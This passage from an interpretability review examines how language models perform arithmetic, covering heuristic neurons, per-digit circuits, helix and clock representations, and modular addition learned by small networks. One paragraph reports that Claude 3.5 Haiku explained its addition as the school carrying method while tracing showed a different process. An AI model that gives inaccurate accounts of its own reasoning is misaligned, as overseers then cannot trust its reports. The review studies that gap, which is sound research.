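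Many of the comparison neurons were probably inactive on the problem, so removing them could do little damage. Still, the experiment shows that someone who knows only the labels and the problem can pick out neurons that matter. It doesn't show how those neurons work together, and *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that some may be fragments of circuits that work digit by digit.

### Where the rules fail

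The four models differ greatly in how well they do arithmetic. These are the accuracies that Nikankin and colleagues report for operands up to 300:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores of the two older models overstate how well they divide, because the task ignores remainders and so the answer to half of the division problems is 0.

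The researchers considered two explanations for Llama 3 8B's mistakes. Too few heuristics might apply to a problem, or the right ones might apply but add too little to the correct answer. They compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, which counts against the first explanation. But their total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower on those problems, which supports the second.

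A bag of heuristics should fail in roughly this way, but the evidence is weak. The difference was small, and the comparison covered only the score of the correct answer. Whether the model gets a problem right also depends on how much the same neurons raise the scores of wrong answers.

### How the rules develop in training

A network could start with one method and later replace it with another. To find out whether this happens in arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia 6.9B that its developers had published from different points in training. The copies ranged from step 23,000, the first at which they judged the model's arithmetic to be good, to the last step, 143,000.

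The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons that would remain in it already accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. The researchers also repeated the second ablation experiment at each stage. Removing 25 applicable heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero every time, so they found no sign of an earlier competing mechanism.

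Pythia 6.9B might still have used a different method before step 23,000. It is also a weak example, since even the finished model gets only 4% of subtraction problems right. The ablations used only problems that each copy of the model had solved, so they explain its correct answers but not most of its behaviour on subtraction.

Models can learn other tasks differently. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed four sizes of the open model OLMo-2 as they learned to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country that appeared more often in the training text, which favours France. Later they tended to choose by position in the question. Only the two largest models then moved on to choosing by actual area, after about 1 trillion tokens of training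 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 400 billion for the 32-billion-parameter one.

So early heuristics don't always last. But Chan and colleagues inferred the methods from the models' answers, by testing whether frequency, position or true size best predicted them. A model whose answers follow true size might still produce those answers with many simple rules.

### Limits of the arithmetic study

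Nikankin and colleagues point out that people chose the rule types. The 9% of neurons that match none of them might follow rules that nobody thought of, and the labels on the others might only approximate what those neurons do. This matters most for the claim about readability. The study shows that people can describe most of the important neurons one at a time, but a list of 3,200 descriptions is hard to use to explain how a model subtracts.

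The models they studied also read several digits as one token, which makes a column algorithm harder to learn. The researchers say that a model with one token per digit might lead to different conclusions. Such a model at least has to spread its answer over several steps. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 4 12B, which writes numbers digit by digit, already holds information about the second digit while it writes the first.

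With operands no larger than 300, the study also can't show how many more rules a model would need for longer numbers.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

An early result suggested that the heuristics don't depend on the exact symbols in a problem, so a model wouldn't need new ones for "226 minus 68" or for a story about apples. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) compared the 400 most important output dimensions of an MLP layer in GPT-J for problems written in numerals and in number words, and found that half were the same. Between arithmetic and factual questions, the overlap was 9 to 10%, about what would be expected by chance.

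In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested the idea on individual neurons in three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, short word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied widely with the form. For example, the 8B model got 75% of multiplication problems right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words.

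They ranked the neurons separately for each form and looked for those that ranked high in all three. For addition in the 8B model, taking the top 200 neurons per layer gave 3,200 neurons for each form, and 784 of these, about a quarter, were shared by all three. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number of shared neurons would be less than one. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one form.

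The model kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction when the researchers kept the shared neurons and replaced the other late MLP neurons with their averages, provided the shared set came from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed larger sets. Removing only the shared neurons greatly reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. These tests left all the attention heads and the first half of the network intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only when they receive input already processed by the rest of the model.

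Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. When the model had failed on the symbolic form, this corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Results for division were less consistent. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost no failures.

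The researchers conclude that the model uses the same circuit for different forms and fails when that circuit has the wrong activations. The experiment supports this for the last stage of the calculation. But activations from a successful run already carry a lot of information about the right answer, so it isn't surprising that they produce it. The experiment doesn't locate the original fault, which may lie earlier, for instance in how the model finds the operands in a sentence.

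Naganna and colleagues also classified the shared neurons by rule type, using the same matching method and threshold as in the earlier study. Averaged over the four operators, only 30.6% received exactly the same set of rule types in all three forms, ranging from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. These figures are far above chance, which is about 5% or less, and partial agreement was much more common. The same neuron may follow somewhat different rules in a sentence and in an equation, or the labels may be too imprecise to show that the rule is the same.

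Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) reached a compatible result with different methods in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* In five models, they compared circuits made of connections between whole attention heads and MLPs, using problems with three numbers, such as 2 × 1 + 3. The circuits for numerals and number words were similar, but the circuit for spelling out the same expression without calculating it was different, so the type of task mattered more than the symbols.

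The result for school word problems was less clear. Their circuits fell somewhere between those for calculating and those for converting between numerals and words. Unlike the problems Naganna and colleagues used, these take several steps, and the models solved only 11 to 37% of them.

Kisako and colleagues also asked the models which part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 × 5 in 6 + 2 × 5. A model that calculates step by step has to identify that part. Yet the circuit for answering this question and the circuit for calculating could not fully do each other's task. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models may handle several terms at once, perhaps with a bag of heuristics.

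### Comparing quantities with units

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) later applied the same description to comparing quantities, in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They asked models questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. The exact method is to convert both to the same unit. A rougher method treats the larger number, 110, as evidence for 110 cm and the larger unit, metres, as evidence for 1.2 m.

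They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on metric and imperial lengths and weights. To measure how close a comparison is, they used the quantity margin

M = [log r₁ − log r₂] + [log s₁ − log s₂],

where r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units. A positive M means that the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute about 1.96 and the units contribute −2, so M is about −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models were accurate when M was far from zero and made many more mistakes near it. Qwen3 reads numbers mostly one digit at a time and Olmo 3 mainly in groups of three, but both showed this pattern.

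An exact method with noisy measurements would also make mistakes on close comparisons, so the mistakes alone don't reveal the method. Sasaki and colleagues therefore tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, M alone accounted for 69% of the variation. Two yes-or-no cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, accounted for 82% on their own.

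The difference was much greater in close comparisons, where one quantity was at most about 1.6 times the other. There M accounted for 2% of the variation and the two cues for 76%. Metric units of length differ by at least a factor of ten, so in close comparisons with different units the larger number always comes with the smaller unit. The cues then conflict, and the model's preference depends on how much weight it gives to each.

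A model that writes out its reasoning can do better. Sasaki and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Thinking often converts the units explicitly, for example turning 4.597 cm into 45.97 mm before comparing it with 46.431 mm. So models use the rough method when they answer immediately, but models in the same family can carry out the exact procedure in text.

Finally, the researchers trained a method to find one part of a model's internal vectors that carries the difference between the numbers and another that carries the difference between the units. They then replaced each part with its value from another problem. Qwen3-4B-Base gave the answer implied by the two new differences in about 88 to 96% of cases, depending on the layer and the training run, where guessing would give 50%. Replacing the two quantities themselves, expressed on a common scale, worked less well.

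This last experiment supports the heuristic account less than it might seem to, because the researchers computed the expected answer with the exact rule, which adds the two differences and checks whether the total is positive. The experiment therefore shows that the model represents and uses both a number difference and a unit difference. The yes-or-no cues provide the evidence that it combines them only approximately.

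By their definition, a comparison rule is a heuristic if it gives the wrong answer on at least one input. Comparing only the numbers is a heuristic, and so is comparing only the units, but adding the two differences with equal weights always gives the right answer. This takes just three small parts with two inputs each: one for the numbers, one for the units and one to combine the results. A sum of heuristics can therefore be both exact and compositionally sparse.

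## Whether the arithmetic rules form a larger structure

The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found describe individual neurons, but many such neurons together might carry out a more orderly computation. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier research on arithmetic in language models into two camps, one reporting algorithms and the other heuristics. In 2025, researchers proposed three larger structures for addition: a separate circuit for each digit, numbers that rotate on circles, and a rough estimate combined with an exact last digit.

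### A circuit for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to a single column of an addition problem. They wrote 1,000 problems with three-digit numbers, such as 347 + 231, in which no column produces a carry. For each column, they grouped the problems by the two digits in it. For example, 347 + 231 and 267 + 521 both have 7 + 1 in the units column, so they fall into the same units group. Each neuron then gets a Fisher score for that column:

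F = (variation between the group averages) / (variation within the groups)

A neuron that responds only to the units digits has the same activation throughout each units group, so its units score is very high. With this many problems and groups, a neuron with random activations would score about 0.06. The cutoffs for including a neuron in a circuit were much higher: 0.6 for units, 0.5 for tens and 0.9 for hundreds.

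In the relevant layers, about 60% of all MLP neurons belong to one of the three resulting circuits, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5% per layer. The difference arises partly because the Fisher score measures whether a neuron responds to certain digits, and a neuron can do that without affecting the answer.

To test whether the circuits do affect the answer, the researchers swapped activations between problems. They ran the model on 347 + 231, which is 578, but gave the neurons in the units circuit the activations they have on 261 + 512, which is 773. The model answered 573, with the units digit of the second answer and the other two digits of the first. The table lists how often a swap changed the answer in exactly the intended digit, over 200 pairs of problems for each operation:

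| Model and operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These are best cases, because Baeumel and colleagues report each circuit at the cutoff that worked best. The swaps were also less clean than the example suggests. Swapping the units circuit in Llama 3 8B lowered the probability of the original sum by 79 percentage points on average. The intended answer gained 31 points, and the answer that took both its units and tens digits from the other problem gained 11. About 30 points went to numbers that don't combine the digits of the two answers.

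A further experiment tested whether the units circuit passes carries to the tens. The researchers again started from 347 + 231 = 578, but took the activations of the units circuit from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the circuit passed on the carry, as in the school method, the model should answer 582. If it supplied only a digit, the answer should be 572. Answers without the carry gained much more probability. The model can add numbers with carries, so it must compute them somewhere, but apparently not in these neurons. The digit circuits therefore resemble three separate additions more than a chain in which each circuit passes its carry to the next.

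The pattern is different in Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. While it prepares the first digit of a three-digit answer, it has a large hundreds circuit, a smaller tens circuit that soon shrinks, and no units circuit.

### Numbers on circles

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported that a version of GPT-2 given extra training on addition relies on Fourier features, which are waves that repeat at regular intervals along the number line. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for these features in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such extra training. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With instructions in the prompt, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

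A wave of period 10 works like a clock face with ten hours. The numbers 6, 36 and 96 all have the same position on it, so the position gives the last digit. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave of period 100 goes round only once between 0 and 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models represent a number a by its position on four such circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line:

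h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Here h(a) is the vector at the number's position in the text, and C is a fixed matrix that the researchers fitted to the model. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring, so they call this a generalized helix. It has nine terms, whereas the vectors in GPT-J have 4,096 entries.

One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix was to run the model on a problem with a different first number, then replace that number's vector with the helix's approximation of the original number's vector. In the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21 on average. Restoring the original vector raised it by 8.34, while using a polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility.

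The helix did less well on some other tasks. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, the helix raised the logit by 5.16, while a standard nine-dimensional summary of the same vectors raised it by 6.65. The vectors therefore seem to contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models add numbers by adding their angles on the circles, a method known as the "Clock" algorithm from earlier work on small networks. For 36 + 59, each step on the circle of period 10 is 36 degrees, which puts 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle of period 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, so the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees. They add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

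In GPT-J, this seems to happen in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of both numbers to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. The model can still solve 80% of the problems when all but 4,587 of its neurons, about 1%, are set to their average values. Replacing the inputs to these 4,587 neurons with fitted waves preserved about three quarters of that performance.

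The middle stage is the least understood. Adding two vectors doesn't add their angles. That takes multiplication, as in the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J does these multiplications. They show that the computation takes the helices of the two numbers as input and produces the helix of the sum, but a lookup table for last digits could produce the same output. The helix of the sum also explained less of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour than of GPT-J's. They suggest that the Clock may be only one of several methods that models combine.

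### A rough sum and an exact last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained 30 million units, called features, to replace the model's MLP neurons with something easier to interpret. Then they traced which features influenced which others on this problem, and checked the main connections by suppressing features in the original model.

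Researchers found two paths for adding 36 and 59. In the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

This method doesn't need a separate carry. The last digits narrow the answer to 85, 95 or 105, and the right one is the closest to the rough sum, if that sum is off by less than 5.

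The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a table of one-digit sums. A simple neuron couldn't recognize every sum ending in 5 directly from the two last digits. Such a neuron adds a weight f(a) for the first digit to a weight g(b) for the second, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Since

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)],

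at least one of the totals on the right must also exceed the threshold, so the neuron fires for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4 as well. The network needs an intermediate step with narrower detectors, such as one for 6 + 9, before it can represent "ends in 5".

The model also uses the same table entry outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 and 9 active in tables of astronomical measurements, in a column of costs that grew by a fixed amount, and in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 of that journal appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995.

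Claude 3.5 Haiku can also use such a result as an intermediate step, which a pure bag of heuristics would not allow. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but they also activate features that contribute to the final answer, 27.

A model's explanation of its arithmetic is poor evidence of how it calculates. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This was wrong, because they found the same rough path and last-digit path active when it answered 95 in that conversation. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process.

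This tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The substitute features also reproduce the original model imperfectly.

### One neuron with three descriptions

These accounts may conflict less than their names suggest. Imagine a neuron that fires whenever the answer ends in 8. It can count as a heuristic, as a member of the units circuit, or as a combination of waves that repeat every ten numbers. The last description can be exact. If θ = 36° × (n − 8), then

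f(n) = 1/10 + 1/5 · (cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ + cos 4θ) + 1/10 · cos 5θ

equals 1 when the whole number n ends in 8, and 0 otherwise. Its waves have periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. Anything that depends only on the last digit has a similar formula, so a description in digits can always become one in waves, and the other way round.

The helix includes only three of these periods, 10, 5 and 2. Without the other two waves, f(n) is 0.6 for numbers ending in 8 and about 0.22 for those ending in 7 or 9, so a neuron like this would still respond most strongly to 8 but also weakly to neighbouring digits. The rule and the wave can therefore make different predictions, but only about the exact shape of the response.

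The methods that researchers used to label neurons mostly ignore that shape. Nikankin and colleagues checked which problems activated a neuron most strongly. A neuron whose activation is a smooth wave of period 10 that peaks at 8 and never goes below zero would be labeled "the answer ends in 8", because answers ending in 8 activate it most strongly. It would also get a very high Fisher score for the units column, since the units digits determine its activation. The same neuron could therefore appear in all three studies under different labels.

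Baeumel and colleagues suggest much the same about heuristics and digits. They examined the 20 highest-scoring neurons of each digit circuit in each of ten layers. One neuron in the units circuit responded to even answers, and one in the hundreds circuit responded to answers from 900 to 999. In general, a neuron's rule suited its circuit. They call this analysis preliminary. The match is also partly built into the method, because a neuron that responds to even answers will inevitably score highly for the units column.

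Labels can also overlap within one description. Naganna and colleagues write that a single neuron may take part in several heuristics, and a neuron that prefers answers ending in 8 could also match a rule about remainders on division by 5.

### Evidence that fits every description

Ablating a single neuron can't show which of the three accounts is right. If the neuron fires mainly for answers ending in 8, removing it should hurt those answers most under all three accounts.

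Finding waves in the model's vectors is also weak evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every language model it examined. It found the same periods in a plain count of how often each number appears in training text, with no model involved. People presumably write round numbers more often than others, which is enough to make the counts periodic.

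They also trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, and tested whether a simple linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its vector. In a transformer, the classifier scored 85 for remainders after division by 10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In an LSTM, an older kind of network, it scored at chance, even though the LSTM's vectors had a stronger wave of period 10.

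Fu and colleagues prove that a wave is necessary but not sufficient for such a classifier to succeed. A wave of period 10 means that the average vector for numbers ending in 8 differs from the averages for other last digits. But the vectors for 8, 18, 28 and so on may be so spread out around their average that they overlap with those for numbers ending in other digits, and then no straight boundary can separate them. In another experiment, they replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, while preserving how often each number occurred. The waves remained, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

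This means that a wave in the input vectors is weak evidence of how a model adds, but it doesn't undermine the patching experiments on GPT-J, which showed that changing the helix changes the answer. Fu and colleagues also trained models from scratch on addition. The models developed circular representations when the answer took several tokens, but the representations depended on the training method when it took only one. Models trained on the same task can therefore develop different internal representations.

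### Experiments that can separate the accounts

The accounts do make different predictions in some cases, and the carry experiment is one of them. It counts against the school method.

It could also help decide between a tens circuit and a rough sum. After the swap in the example above, the last digit becomes 2 while the rest of the network still has the information for 578. A tens circuit would keep the 7 and give 572. A rough sum centred on 578 would favour 582, which is 4 away, over 572, which is 6 away. Baeumel and colleagues found that answers like 572 gained the most, which supports the tens circuit. But their test combined many pairs of problems, and the two accounts predict the same answer for some of them. If the new digit were 6, for example, both would predict 576. A stricter test would use only pairs for which the predictions differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku might also work differently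 from Llama 3.

Researchers could test whether a neuron's response is better described by a sharp rule or by a few waves. They could fit both descriptions to the neuron's activations on some of the problems, with the same number of adjustable values in each, and compare how well they predict its activations on the rest. The rule should do better if the neuron responds only to answers ending in 8, and the waves should do better if it also responds a little to answers ending in 7 or 9.

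Another test is to give the model a task whose natural cycle isn't ten.

### Months, hours and plain addition

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used such tasks and came closest to connecting the waves with individual neurons. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle of 12 and could in principle find the answer by rotating that circle.

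The researchers trained a method to find the part of the model's internal vector that carries the sum. They copied this part from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. If the model had already worked out the month, the copied part should have made it answer "February" or 2. In more than 60% of cases it instead gave the full sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. The extra 100 fits the wave account, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100. But it also fits a digit account in which the copied part contains only the units and tens.

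Copying the sum also helped locate the model's mistakes. When the model had answered a question about months incorrectly, such as 20 months after October, the copied part still produced the correct sum in 63% of trials. In those cases the model had added correctly and made its mistake when converting the sum to a month.

The addition takes place largely in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues selected 28 neurons there, about 0.2% of the layer's total, whose output vectors lie largely in the part that carries the sum. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other MLP neurons in that layer to zero left accuracy at 86%. For questions about months with offsets up to 12, accuracy fell from 81% to 37% without the 28 neurons and was 78% when they were the only MLP neurons left active in the layer. These tests left the other layers intact, so they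 don't show that the 28 neurons can add on their own.

The 28 neurons fall into six groups, with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The neurons in each group respond in waves of that period and write to the circle of the same period, even though the selection ignored periods. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points roughly to the right position on the circle. For 18 + 4, the arrows for periods 5 and 10 both point to 2.

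*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's summary of a study done at the company, suggests why small circles are useful even though a circle of period 100 could in principle represent every sum below 100. On the large circle, consecutive numbers such as 16 and 17 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise can confuse them. On the circle of period 2, 17 is directly opposite both 16 and 18.

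The period-2 group supports this explanation. It has two neurons, one that fires when the sum is odd and one that helps when it is even. Without them, the model shifted probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it, which have the wrong parity. A table of last digits wouldn't obviously need separate neurons for parity, so this result favours waves over whole digits as the basic parts.

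The study also offers a possible source for the multiplications that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP neuron computes two values from its input and multiplies them. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one value that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. In one neuron with period 5, the first value is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5.

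Although that neuron looks like a lookup-table entry for 0 + 1 modulo 5, a full table for period 5 would have 25 entries, and the group has only six neurons. Six are enough for a method based on waves, because the trigonometric identities need only four products for each circle. This favours waves, though the selection may have missed some neurons. The argument is clearer for hours than for plain addition, where all 28 neurons mix the two numbers in both readings.

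Feucht and colleagues could also change the model's answers by directly moving positions on the circles, but only after making the circles ten times their natural size. A signal that strong may produce the unnatural internal states that Grant and colleagues warned about. The intervention worked well on average but largely failed on some questions, including which month comes three months after January. Goodfire describes the resulting account as "compelling, but incomplete". The model also seemed to number the weekdays with an unexplained shift of four.

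Llama 3.1 8B seems to combine an algorithm with something close to a bag of heuristics. The overall method is an algorithm because the model first computes a sum and then converts it to a month or an hour. Within the addition step, six groups of neurons work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Each group handles a small problem that depends on only two remainders, and the model reuses most of the same neurons across tasks. The claim about learned networks predicts this kind of structure, and six groups are much easier to interpret than thousands of separate rules. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they did not work out how it converts a sum such as 14 into February.

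## Modular addition in small networks

Turning 14 into February is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Llama 3.1 8B learned to do this from text, along with everything else it can do. A small network trained only on modular addition is much easier to analyze, and such networks have become the standard example of a clean algorithm learned in training.

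### From memorized sums to a method

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute a + b modulo 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. They trained the network repeatedly on about 3,800 (30%) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs and kept the rest for testing.

After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs (epochs), the network had memorized those pairs but still did badly on unseen ones. At around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues, who first described this kind of delayed jump in 2022, called it grokking.

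The network must have learned something other than a table of the training pairs, because such a table contains no answers for other pairs. Its architecture was the same before and after the jump, so the new structure came from training. This is the kind of evidence needed to support the claim about learned networks.

### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights that the network had learned what is now called the Clock, the method of adding angles that Kantamneni and Tegmark later reported in GPT-J. Each frequency k has its own circle, on which the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113. The attention and MLP layers do the multiplications that adding the angles requires, and the output weights then compare the summed angle with every candidate answer c:

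logit(c) ≈ Σ αₖ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Here αₖ is the strength of frequency k. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. The network needs no separate step to take the remainder, because adding 113 to a number changes its angle by k full turns.

One frequency on its own is almost useless. With k = 14, changing c by 8 turns the angle by 112/113 of a circle, so the cosine falls only from 1 to 0.998. The table shows how three of the network's frequencies, with equal strengths, score some candidate answers to 50 + 80:

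| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | −0.418 | −0.41 |
| 59 | 0.288 | 0.998 | −0.468 | 0.82 |
| 67 | 0.341 | −0.997 | 0.998 | 0.34 |
| 65 | 0.945 | 0.672 | 0.849 | 2.47 |

The candidates 25, 59 and 67 each nearly tie with the right answer, 17, at one of the first three frequencies, but their scores at the other two lower their totals. No wrong answer has a higher total than 65, which scores fairly well at all three. Adding the fourth and fifth frequencies widens the gap, so that the right answer gets 5 and no wrong answer gets more than 2.59.

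The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the logits. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 each closely fit a formula made of waves of a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the values from that formula raised the error on unseen pairs by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the error, while removing everything else cut it by 70%. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

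### Votes that cancel each other's errors

This method has something in common with a bag of heuristics. Each frequency raises the scores of many wrong answers along with the right one, no single frequency is enough to identify the right answer, and they can be added in any order.

The resemblance is even closer for single neurons. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a simpler network without attention that adds modulo 23 with 512 neurons. If each neuron squares its input (a simplification that barely affects the trained network's results), a neuron with wave ω and phase φ contributes the following to the score of answer j for inputs x and y, up to a constant:

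cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · [cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)]

Only the first term in the brackets indicates the right answer. The second doesn't depend on the inputs and can be twice as large, so a single neuron doesn't reliably indicate the sum. But the second and third terms depend on the neuron's phase, and the phases are spread evenly around the circle, so these two terms cancel when the neurons' outputs are added. He et al. call this majority voting.

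Combining the frequencies does not remove all the error. When all frequencies are equally represented, the scores for twice each input also rise, by half as much as the score for the right answer. For 3 + 8, the scores up to a common factor are 10.5 for 11, 4.75 for 6 and 16, and −1 for everything else.

By the definition used here, each of these neurons is a heuristic. Unlike the arithmetic neurons in Llama 3 8B, they all follow one formula, which covers every input and varies only in frequency and phase. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 does not help when the answer is 400, so a model that relies on such rules needs other, possibly weaker, rules there. In the modular network, the same cancellation works for all 12,769 pairs, including the 70% left out of training. Nanda's transformer also computes angles first, then products, then scores. Finding that a network adds up many weak signals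 therefore does not show that it lacks a compact method.

The number of neurons a network uses is also a poor guide to how many separate rules it has learned. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 with 256 neurons in each hidden layer. Under ordinary training, the first layer used the equivalent of about 154 neurons. Rescaling the learning signals to be the same size for every neuron in that layer raised this to about 254. Both networks learned the same wave method, and their accuracy on unseen pairs was similar (99.8% and 97.6%). With layers of 2,048 neurons, the counts were 332 and 2,046. So the 3,200 neurons per operator in Llama 3 8B could in principle carry out far fewer than 3,200 separate rules.

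### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks similar to Nanda's often use an algorithm other than the Clock. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, and in some of them held the attention constant so that it could not help with multiplication.

Those networks seemed to average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour dial, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both make 4, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the line from the centre through 2. The midpoint's direction gives the sum, and the network can find it using only absolute values, which MLP neurons compute easily. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc.

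The Pizza algorithm cannot determine the sum from a single circle when the two inputs are opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. For inputs a and b on a circle of frequency k, a Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, where p is the modulus. This factor is close to zero when the inputs are nearly opposite. The network compensates by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one network, a single circle gave the correct answer for 32.8% of all pairs, and three circles together gave it for 91.4%. The circles behave much like overlapping heuristics, each reliable on part of the domain, even though they all follow one formula.

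Most of the networks didn't fit either description neatly. Among those that solved the task perfectly, only 34% of one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left mostly unexplained. Their test was strict, since a network could fail it by mixing two waves in one direction of its internal space. Still, the tidy cases were a minority in this experiment, which matters when modular addition is cited as proof that networks learn tidy algorithms.

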